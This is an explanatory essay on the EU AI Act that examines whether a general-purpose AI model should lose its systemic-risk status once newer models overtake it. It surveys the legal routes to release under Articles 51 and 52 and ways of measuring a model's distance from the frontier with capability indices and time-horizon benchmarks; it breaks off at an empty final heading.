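# Whether an AI model should lose its systemic-risk status once newer models overtake it

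## What systemic-risk status is and how a model comes to be overtaken

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, regulates AI products and the AI models inside them. It places extra duties on the companies behind the most advanced models, which the law calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model usually joins this class because few others can match it at the time. Better models then appear, often within months, but businesses and the public may go on using the older one for years. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, alone enforces this part of the Act, so it has to decide whether the extra duties should continue for a model that has fallen far behind but is still in use.

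### Models, providers and training compute

An AI model is the trained core of an AI product. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act distinguishes it from an AI system, which adds components such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system that uses a language model to write its answers. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks competently, and other firms can build it into many products. The full definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, excludes models still at the research or prototype stage.

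That definition gives companies no simple test to run, so the European Commission offered a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out its non-binding interpretation of the law. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition however much computing went into training it.

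The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, free or for a fee. Companies based outside the EU are also providers if they offer their models in the EU. Some providers sell access to a model that stays on their own servers, while others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

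Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one calculation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, shows that the count is cumulative. It includes the main training run, the generation of artificial training data, and fine-tuning before deployment.

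### A class defined by comparison

Systemic-risk status depends mainly on whether a model has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 3(64), these are capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition compares a model with others without specifying any skill, test score or danger, so the result depends on the date of the comparison.

If C is what a given model can do and F(t) is what the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence, can do at time t, then the model has high-impact capabilities as long as C is at least F(t). This is a simplification, because ability is not really a single number. Newer models overtake an older one because F(t) rises whenever any company releases something better, while C stays the same unless the provider trains the model further. Under the guidelines, the improved version remains the same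 model. Once the provider moves on to a successor, the gap between C and F(t) can only grow.

The European Commission accepts this consequence and expects the bar to move as capabilities increase and risks evolve. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a legal critique of the Act, calls the definition "recursive" because it measures advanced models against other advanced models. This circularity is a limited problem at launch, when a regulator can compare a new model with its rivals. It is a bigger problem later, because the definition does not indicate how far behind a model must fall, or at which tasks, before it no longer "matches" the best.

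Article 3(65) bases its definition of systemic risk on this comparison. The risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach (how many people and businesses use it) or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of firms that build on the model and pass their products on. The definition therefore combines a comparison with other models and a list of harms. The two rarely conflict while a model is at the frontier, but years later it may no longer match the most advanced models and still be able to cause the listed harms.

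Providers and regulators cannot measure all of a model's abilities before it exists, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. The compute presumption in Article 51(2) treats a model as having high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A page that predates the guidelines, put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros. Carey reports an estimate that about twenty-five models were above the threshold as of 2025, all from private companies.

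The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability but defends it as practical. Compute is typically proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the number of training examples, and a provider can estimate it in advance. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will cross it. Because companies allocate computing before they begin training, a provider may have to give notice before the main run starts.

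A model's training compute never goes down, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train will still be above the present line in ten years, wherever the frontier has moved. Carey objects to the compute line on other grounds, arguing that a model below it could pose systemic risk if someone integrated it into critical infrastructure and that a model above it might pose none. Those errors exist from the day a model is classified. As the model ages, a further error appears and grows with every improvement at the frontier, unless someone moves the line or reviews the model.

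Besides the compute route, the Commission can give a model systemic-risk status by its own decision, known as designation, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that meet the main test. Recital 111 lists the number of business and end users among the factors to weigh, so a model's reach can count in its own right. How a model gained the status also affects how it can legally lose it.

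### What the status requires and what release would end

Systemic-risk status brings four continuing duties in addition to the initial notification, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on its guidelines.

The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and documenting the results. The provider must also assess and mitigate EU-level risks that may come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models, and where appropriate to national authorities. It must also secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against threats such as theft of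 the model.

The European Commission requires risk assessment and mitigation to continue throughout each model's lifecycle, from the main training run through its availability and use. Because evaluation tools must reflect the state of the art, a provider may have to put an unchanged model through newer tests. The guidelines allow a provider to develop some safeguards once and apply them to all its models. A company that also sells a frontier model will already have much of this work in place, so covering an old model too should cost it comparatively little. A company whose only model with systemic-risk status is an overtaken one has to maintain the safeguards for that model alone, so it has the most to gain from losing the status.

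A provider whose model lost its systemic-risk status would still have the duties that apply to every provider. It would have to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, follow a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. A provider outside the EU would still need a representative there.

For providers of some open-weight models, losing systemic-risk status would end more than the four extra duties. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from several ordinary duties, but only if the model lacks systemic-risk status. The exemption also requires that the model's parameters are downloadable, its licence allows use, modification and distribution, the provider does not monetise it, and information on its architecture and usage is public. The table follows the European Commission's list.

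| Duty | While the status lasts | After release | After release, if the open-source exemption applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | yes | no | no |
| Systemic-risk assessment and mitigation | yes | no | no |
| Serious-incident reporting | yes | no | no |
| Cybersecurity protection | yes | no | no |
| Technical documentation for authorities | yes | yes | no |
| Documentation for downstream firms | yes | yes | no |
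| EU representative (non-EU providers) | yes | yes | no |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes |

Losing systemic-risk status would not affect the Act's separate rules for AI systems either. A high-risk recruitment tool, for example, would still have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems whichever model it ran on.

### Rank or capability

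On one view, a model should lose its systemic-risk status when it is no longer among the leading models, because the law created the class for them. The law's wording strongly supports this view, since a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities is hard to attribute to a model that no longer has them. The European Commission described the class as the most advanced models "at that point in time", along with those of equivalent impact, and expected its membership to change as the state of the art advanced and society adapted. The view also has a practical basis, since models that push the state of the art may bring risks nobody has seen before, and a regulator with limited staff can do more good by watching those models. A test that judges a model by its distance from the frontier is a relative standard.

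On the other view, harm follows from what a model can do, which doesn't change when a better model appears. A model that can give useful help to someone trying to make a chemical weapon can still give that help after a competitor releases a stronger one. Recital 110, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, supports this view by stating that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its lifecycle. The European Commission also accepts that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risk through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and extends what it can do). An absolute standard tests a model's abilities regardless of what other models can do.

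### When the duties apply

Many of the models most likely to have fallen behind are also the last that must comply. According to the European Commission's summary page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market after that date. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

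The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, still shows the chapter on general-purpose models applying from August 2025 and enforcement starting in August 2026.

As of October 2026, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for about two months. A provider that launched a model in March 2025 has 29 months from launch to comply fully. By then the model may be several generations behind, and the provider may want to argue for its release from systemic-risk status before completing the first full round of evaluations.

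## Finding the legal way out of the status

How a model can lose its systemic-risk status depends on how it got that status. Most models with the status probably have it because of the compute presumption. The Commission can also designate a model after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, or because the provider failed to give the required notice. A provider can contest the compute presumption at the start, but no express procedure lets it do so years later, after newer models have overtaken its own.

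### Models caught by the compute presumption

A model has systemic-risk status if it meets either of the two conditions in Article 51(1). In the wording of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, point (a) covers high-impact capabilities and point (b) covers designation. The compute presumption applies to point (a), and a provider can try to show that the presumption is misleading for its own model.

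Only the provider can argue that its model should not have the status, and it has to do so when it notifies the Commission. Article 52(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, allows the provider to present arguments "with its notification" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them, and the model keeps the status.

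Paragraphs 33 to 42 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover this procedure in detail. A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities and therefore presents no systemic risks. It can also concede that the model has those capabilities but argue that it still presents no systemic risks. The provider of an overtaken model would use the first argument.

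The evidence should include benchmark results, achieved or forecast, for example from scaling analyses that project a large model's scores from those of smaller ones. The Commission strongly advises providers to add any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, number of parameters, how they selected the training data, and the tools it will have access to. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

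Lawyers at DLA Piper, writing on the firm's blog Technology's Legal Edge, expect this to be difficult. A provider may have to show that the model has not developed unplanned abilities and will not develop them later, and the Commission has wide discretion in deciding which models count as the most advanced.

Paragraph 38 of the guidelines helps the provider of an ageing model, because the standard it sets rises as the most advanced models improve. Paragraph 39 largely removes this advantage, because the Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, so the provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case than the provider of one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

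Providers often notify the Commission before the main training run, when the evidence consists mostly of forecasts. A company about to pay for such a run will usually expect it to produce a model near the frontier. The best argument for removing an overtaken model's status is that many newer models now outperform it. Its provider therefore could not have made that argument at notification, the only time Article 52(2) provides for.

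A provider that wants its model excluded from the systemic-risk class has to make its case about the model itself. Under paragraph 40, the Commission will not exclude a model because its provider has reduced the risk or plans to. If a company puts an old model behind filters that block questions about weapons, the model keeps its status, although the filters count towards the company's duty to mitigate risk.

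If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The extra duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider.

That release is conditional. Under paragraph 42, the provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on seriously incomplete or incorrect information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. For example, a provider whose model was released because it was weak at programming would probably have to notify again before further training that made it a leading model for programming. The Commission can also later designate a released model based on the Annex XIII criteria.

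The guidelines expressly let the Commission reopen a case if a released model improves, but they contain no matching rule for a provider whose model falls behind the leading models after the Commission has rejected its arguments.

### Models designated on the Annex XIII criteria

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts who support enforcement. Shortly before enforcement began in August 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the panel had 60 members and had held its first meeting.

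Annex XIII, as adopted in 2024, lists seven criteria for the Commission to weigh:

- the number of parameters in the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmark results and other evaluations of capability, including how autonomously the model works, how well it adapts to new tasks and which tools it can use;
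- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

The European Commission assesses the listed criteria together, so meeting any one of them is not automatically enough. However, in its guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can amend the list by a delegated act, which changes technical parts of an EU law without a new law.

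Article 52(5) allows a provider whose model the Commission designated this way to submit a reasoned request for reassessment. The Commission then reviews whether the model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks on the Annex XIII criteria. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The provider must wait at least six months after the designation to make a request, and at least another six months after any reassessment that leaves the status in place.

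The Commission must take a provider's request for reassessment into account, but it "may decide" whether to reassess, and Article 52(5) sets no deadline for a reply. If the Commission declines to reassess, the wording imposes no new waiting period, so the provider could apparently ask again at once. Because the request must give new reasons, a provider that thinks the designation was wrong from the start cannot use reassessment to reargue it. It would have to challenge the decision in the EU courts, within the short time limit under EU law.

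Newer models are a good example of a new reason, since their release dates and test results are public and can be compared with the date of designation. How much they help depends on why the Commission designated the model. The model's parameters, training data and input types do not change with age, and its training compute can only increase. Its benchmark scores also stay the same, but their significance changes as other models pass them. If the Commission designated the model because its capabilities were equivalent to those at the frontier, evidence that a dozen models now score much higher is directly relevant to that reason.

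Being overtaken by newer models helps a provider much less if the Commission designated its model for its reach. Suppose a model had 40,000 registered business users in the EU at designation and has 15,000 two years later, when several rivals have overtaken it. It is still above the 10,000 at which Annex XIII presumes high reach, so the provider would have to show that this reach no longer amounts to an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models. Companies that have built a model into their products can keep using it long after it has fallen behind newer ones, so designations based on reach may last longest.

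### Models whose provider failed to notify

If the Commission discovers a model presenting systemic risks that nobody notified it about, it may designate the model under Article 52(1). According to the European Commission, the provider owes the extra duties from the moment the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), not from the date of the decision. The provider may also face a fine under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal briefings. A provider whose model the Commission designates on the Annex XIII criteria owes the duties only from when it learns of the decision.

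Reassessment under Article 52(5) covers only models designated "pursuant to paragraph 4", a limit that paragraph 47 of the guidelines repeats, so it excludes these models. Article 52(2) does not obviously help either, because it covers arguments submitted with a notification, and here the provider did not notify the Commission. A provider could send a late notification with arguments before the Commission designates the model, but whether this is possible after designation is unclear.

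Such a provider could cite Recital 111, which provides for reassessment at the request of any provider "whose model has been designated", without mentioning paragraph 4. However, the preceding sentences of the recital concern designation on the Annex XIII criteria, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The narrower wording of Article 52(5) will probably prevail.

The difference makes some sense if a designation for failure to notify only confirms a status the model already had, as the backdated duties suggest. The model would then be in the same legal position as any other model with high-impact capabilities, and its provider would face the same difficulty as the model aged.

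| How the model got the status | Who may ask for release | When | With what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption, Article 51(2) | The provider | With the notification | Substantiated arguments that the model presents no systemic risk, including actual or forecast benchmark results |
| Designation on Annex XIII criteria, Article 52(4) | The provider | At least six months after designation, or after a reassessment that kept the status | Objective, detailed reasons that are new since the designation |
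| Designation after a failure to notify, Article 52(1) | No express right | No date set | None specified |

### When a presumed model falls behind

Suppose a company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and notified the Commission in September 2025. The model was among the best available, so the company offered no arguments against its status. By the end of 2027, dozens of models are better, and the company wants the status to end. It is too late to use Article 52(2), and the company cannot use Article 52(5) because the Commission never designated the model. The Commission's published list of documents that providers should submit to the AI Office includes notifications, requests for reassessment, incident reports and safety documentation, but nothing for a provider that later asks to leave the compute presumption.

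Oddly, the company would have a clearer right to be heard if the Commission had designated its model individually, and an outside firm that modified the model could also be better placed. Under the Commission's guidance, a firm that modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the original training compute becomes the provider of the modified model. If the original model had high-impact capabilities, the firm has to notify the Commission. It could then argue that its modified model is not among the most advanced models of 2027, whereas the original provider had to compare its model with those of 2025.

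On one of two readings of the Act, the status lapses when the model no longer meets the condition for it. Article 51(1) uses the present tense, giving the status to a model that "has" high-impact capabilities. Those capabilities are defined relative to other models, so a model that many others have overtaken no longer fits the definition. The duty in Article 52(6) to keep the list of models with the status "up to date" also fits a class that models can leave, although the list would need updating even if models only ever joined.

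The main difficulty with this reading is the compute presumption, which covers a model of any age unless the provider rebuts it. A provider could not safely conclude on its own that the frontier had moved far enough for its model to lose the status, because the Act does not define how far that is.

On the other reading, the status lasts for the model's whole lifecycle. Under paragraph 27 of the guidelines, a model has the status, and its provider must comply, from the moment the model meets either condition. No paragraph ends the status only because the model's capabilities have become ordinary. Paragraphs 22 to 24 extend the risk duties over the whole lifecycle. An updated model counts as the same model, so an update does not lead to a new notification in which the provider could argue its case again.

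Supporters of this reading can also point to Article 52(5), in which the legislators wrote a procedure for ending the status but limited it to one kind of designation. This suggests that they did not intend one for other models. Supporters can add a practical argument that if the status depended on a daily comparison with the frontier, a model could lose it when a rival launched a better product and regain it if the rival withdrew that product a month later. The AI Office and businesses that build on the model would then have trouble knowing which duties applied.

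I find the textual case for permanent status weaker than it looks.

Paragraphs 22 to 24 set out a provider's obligations while its model has the status, not how long the status lasts, and paragraph 27 covers only when it begins. The limit in Article 52(5) has another plausible explanation. A designation is an individual decision that stays in force until the Commission changes it, so the legislators had to create a way to change it. They may not have needed to do so for a status that follows from meeting a condition.

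The lapse reading fits the definitions better, but that does not mean a provider can stop complying when it believes its model has fallen behind. Under paragraph 42, even a provider whose model never had high-impact capabilities remains bound until the Commission tells it that it has accepted its arguments. It would be strange to give more freedom to a provider whose model did have those capabilities and was later overtaken. The most defensible position is therefore that an overtaken model can leave the class, but only once the Commission agrees. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively.

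### What a provider can do now

A provider could later send the Commission the kind of arguments that Article 52(2) allows with a notification, along with current benchmark comparisons. Article 52 does not forbid the Commission from considering them, and the Commission could say in revised guidelines that it will, without any change to the Act. But it has no express duty to reply. A provider that received a refusal might be able to challenge it in court and obtain a ruling. Until then, it would have to keep meeting the extra duties or risk a fine. Raising the compute threshold under Article 51(3) would make individual requests unnecessary, but it would affect every model below the new threshold.

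Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 may have a better option, because they have a later deadline, 2 August 2027. The European Commission mentions no exception for notification. If the extension covers notification, a provider that has not yet notified could do so in 2027 and attach its arguments then. The Commission compares models at the time of notification, so it would compare a model from March 2025 with the most advanced models of 2027.

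A model launched in September 2025 would have no such opportunity, although it might be the more capable of the two. If the older model's provider waited, the Commission might decide that the duty to notify had already arisen and designate the model under Article 52(1). A provider that has already notified has probably lost this opportunity.

### The public record up to December 2026

The EU could have closed the gap in 2026 but did not. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends Articles 50 and 56 but not Articles 51 and 52. Its recitals, which explain the changes, mention no change to Annex XIII. This is weak evidence that the legislators wanted the status to be permanent, because the amendments dealt mostly with delays and simpler rules for high-risk AI systems, and the recitals do not discuss how a general-purpose model might lose its status.

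Enforcement has begun, but not on this question. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December 2026) that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic-risk status received additional questions about their extra duties. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and reports that the Commission has not named the recipients, though one of its executive vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

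As of early December 2026, no reassessment request, release decision or court ruling on Article 52 appears to be public. Providers file their documents through a confidential platform, so a request could be pending without outsiders knowing. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic-risk status, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but that list does not appear to be public either. Until it is, a business that builds on an older model has no official way to check whether the model still has the status, unless its provider discloses it.

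## Measuring how far behind the frontier the model is

A provider that asks for release, by whichever route, will argue that newer models have overtaken its own. To test that claim, someone has to decide which models count as "the most advanced", how far below them a model must fall before it stops matching them, and whether to compare models overall or task by task. In the notation used earlier, a model with capability C is overtaken when F(t) − C exceeds a margin m. Published indices now provide usable numbers for C and F(t), but someone still has to choose m.

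### One scale from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to many models. A single benchmark is a poor way to compare models released years apart, because a test that was hard for 2023 models is too easy for 2026 models, and the older models would score near zero on a test that is hard for the newer ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models that took different benchmarks. The index links benchmarks through the models that took more than one. Suppose that older models took test A, newer models took test B, and a few took both, scoring 80% on A and 20% on B. Test B is then harder, and a model that scores 60% on B is stronger than one that scores 60% on A, even if the two never took the same test. The index includes 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and over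 50 according to a more recent Epoch analysis.

The formula, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out, predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the scores it has collected. With α set to 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and a model one unit stronger should score 73%. On a test that is already easy for both, the same one-unit improvement might raise the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A far weaker old model can therefore score almost as well as the newest one on an easy benchmark, so a near-tie there is little reason to keep the old model in the systemic-risk class.

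The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a single score means nothing on its own, though differences between scores are meaningful. It also acknowledges that developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and that a specialised model may get a low score even if it is very good in its own field.

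The index simplifies by putting everything on one scale. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), describes methods for combining benchmarks as largely untested, but reports that the results agree with experts' views of the models. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* is more sceptical. It compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions fix the size of each step, so a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale need not be the same improvement as a ten-point gain at the top. This is a fair objection to reading much into an exact number of points, but a weaker one to the claim that a model forty points down is far behind.

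### GPT-4 against GPT-6 Astra

Epoch scores GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 125.8, with an uncertainty range of about 121 to 133. Epoch's page for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, lists a score of 167, and Lee's later breakdown, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives 166. GPT-4 is about 41 points behind.

Epoch's trend line for the frontier rises by about 14 points a year from September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra is about 16 points a year. At those rates, 41 points is between two and a half and three years of progress. The two models 41 points apart were released three and a half years apart, because the frontier moved more slowly in GPT-4's first year than it has since. The length of time that a gap in points represents therefore depends on the assumed rate of progress, which changes.

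GPT-4 also has more than one score. Epoch puts the June 2023 version at 121.7, four points below the March version, although the ranges overlap. Since an updated version still counts as the same model, a provider and the Commission would first have to agree on which version to compare.

### Why losing first place cannot be the test

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of those 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

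If a model lost its status as soon as it stopped being the best, the class would hold one model at a time and most providers would leave it within two months. The rule would also make the reassessment procedure pointless. None of those 17 models stayed on top for the six-month waiting period, so every designated model would have qualified to lose its status before its provider could apply.

The leader on a given day is also hard to identify. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the increase is within the margin of error. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the index with 161 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, and its later table gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3 and Fable 5 161.0, so on the revised figures Fable 5 never led.

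Different indexes may rank different models first. GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's index in September, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that it scored 61 points, level with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Within days, Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised its index, correcting answer keys and adding tests that it keeps secret so that developers cannot prepare for them. The revised index placed Astra second, four points ahead of Sol. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's top two that month were Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

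### How wide to make the margin

A margin solves most of this, since a model that trails by ten or fifteen points is behind no matter which company leads. The table shows when GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have fallen outside three possible margins, based on Epoch's scores.

| Margin below the leading model | Time the frontier takes to cover it at 14 to 16 points a year | GPT-4 (March 2023) falls outside | GPT-5 (August 2025) falls outside |
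|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 4 months | September 2024 | February 2026 |
| 10 points | about 8 months | September 2024 | April 2026 |
| 15 points | about a year | December 2024 | September 2026 |

The width of the margin made little difference for GPT-4. The frontier was 4 points above it until 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini raised the gap to almost 11, so GPT-4 fell outside the two narrower margins on the same day. GPT-5 stays in the class for six months with a 5-point margin and thirteen months with a 15-point margin.

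A five-point margin is too narrow given the uncertainty in the data. In June 2026 the cutoff would have been 156.29, with Claude Opus 4.7 just above it at 156.31 and GPT-5.4 just below it at 156.22. Epoch's ranges for the two models are almost identical (roughly 153.5 to 164 for both), so the cutoff would have separated two models that can't be distinguished on this evidence.

One way to choose a margin is to find the gap at which the models' ranges stop overlapping. The bottom of GPT-5.5 Pro's range was 158.4. GPT-5.2 was seven and a half points behind, but its range reached 160.3, so the two might have been equally capable. GPT-5 was eleven points behind, and its range stopped at 156.3. This check is probably too strict, because two models that took the same tests share some of the same errors, which makes the gap between them less uncertain than their separate ranges suggest. Even so,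 about ten points looks like the smallest margin that the scores can support with some confidence. The Commission could reasonably choose a wider one as a matter of policy. It could also require the gap to hold after one or two refits of the index, so that a revision of a few tenths of a point doesn't decide a case.

### Which models to compare with

The definition refers to the most advanced "models", in the plural, so the comparison need not be with the single best one. The choice of group matters as much as the margin. In June 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored about 161, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155. If Gemini 3.1 Pro counts as one of the most advanced models, a model needs only 155 to match them, which lowers the threshold by about six points, or about five months of progress. A larger group also protects against outliers, since one exceptional release could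 otherwise make most systemic-risk models eligible to lose that status overnight.

A stronger model that a company hasn't released probably cannot be used to measure the frontier, even if the company has published its scores, because the Act excludes research models and prototypes. Models offered only to a few approved customers are a harder case because they may be on the market, but outsiders have few test results for them.

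Old models have the same shortage of benchmark scores. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Epoch tends to prioritize testing frontier models. An overtaken model may therefore have scores only from benchmarks that current models all pass, and its provider would do well to pay for testing on current benchmarks before arguing that the model should lose its systemic-risk status.

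### Overall or by domain

Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty from the general index and re-estimates the model's capability using only that field's benchmarks. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra, the most advanced model overall, set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, where many companies use AI most, it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

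Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found much the same for its successor in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including biology, cybersecurity and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they rated it poor at software engineering. They picked fields where they expect the best models to matter most and left out government and real estate, and other choices might have produced a different winner.

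The gap in cybersecurity coverage is more serious under the Act. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to build its cyber index. A model could be fifteen points behind on the general index and still be among the best at breaking into computer systems, an ability much closer to the harms listed in the Act than skill at mathematics. The general index works as a first filter, but a model should count as overtaken only if it is also well behind in each field that could produce a systemic risk. The general index cannot replace specialist tests for biology and chemistry.

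Epoch scales all its domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so they can show that one model leads another in cybersecurity, but not whether cybersecurity skills are improving faster than mathematics skills.

### Measuring in hours of human work

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, most of them involving software, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

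METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is at least 270 times GPT-4's time horizon, or about eight doublings. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling, so eight doublings would be about 40 points, close to the gap between GPT-4 and Astra. The agreement is encouraging, but the two measures may share a bias. The essay on the missing y-axis argues that the speed-up both have recorded since 2024 could come partly from how people build benchmarks.

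METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its present set of tasks. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test with questions spread over a wide range of difficulty has only a few at each level, so its results there are noisy. The problem is worse at the far end, because when a model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, the test shows only that its limit lies beyond them. GPT-4 is clearly behind a model at "at least 16 hours". But Claude Opus 4.6 is at about 12 hours, and the leading model's limit could be a third longer than that or several times longer. METR's figures are not precise enough to show which.

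The measurements can also change when the models have not. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, and the values for recent models fell by up to 20%.

### Training compute and rank

The compute presumption looks like a simpler way to rank models, since one number settles the order. Epoch's estimates show how badly it can go wrong:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch index |
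|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

On these figures, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about a sixth of the compute it had used for GPT-4.5 six months earlier, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher. GPT-4.5 was five points behind o1 when it came out, so on a five-point margin it would never have counted as one of the most advanced models, even though its compute was 38 times the threshold for the presumption of systemic risk. A threshold set as a fraction of the largest model's compute would have the same flaw.

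The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out about eight months after GPT-5 and scored almost the same. Epoch estimates that its training compute was just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold, while GPT-4, which scored 24 points lower, is above it. Much of the difference comes from better training methods, which let developers get more capability from each operation.

The estimates are rough. Epoch marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative and has none for many recent models, because their developers don't publish one. The Commission can get better figures, since providers of models above the threshold have to notify it. But even exact figures would measure only how much compute a company used for training, and they would still put the models above in the wrong order unless the GPT-5 estimate is off by a factor of six.

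### How bank regulators handled the same choice

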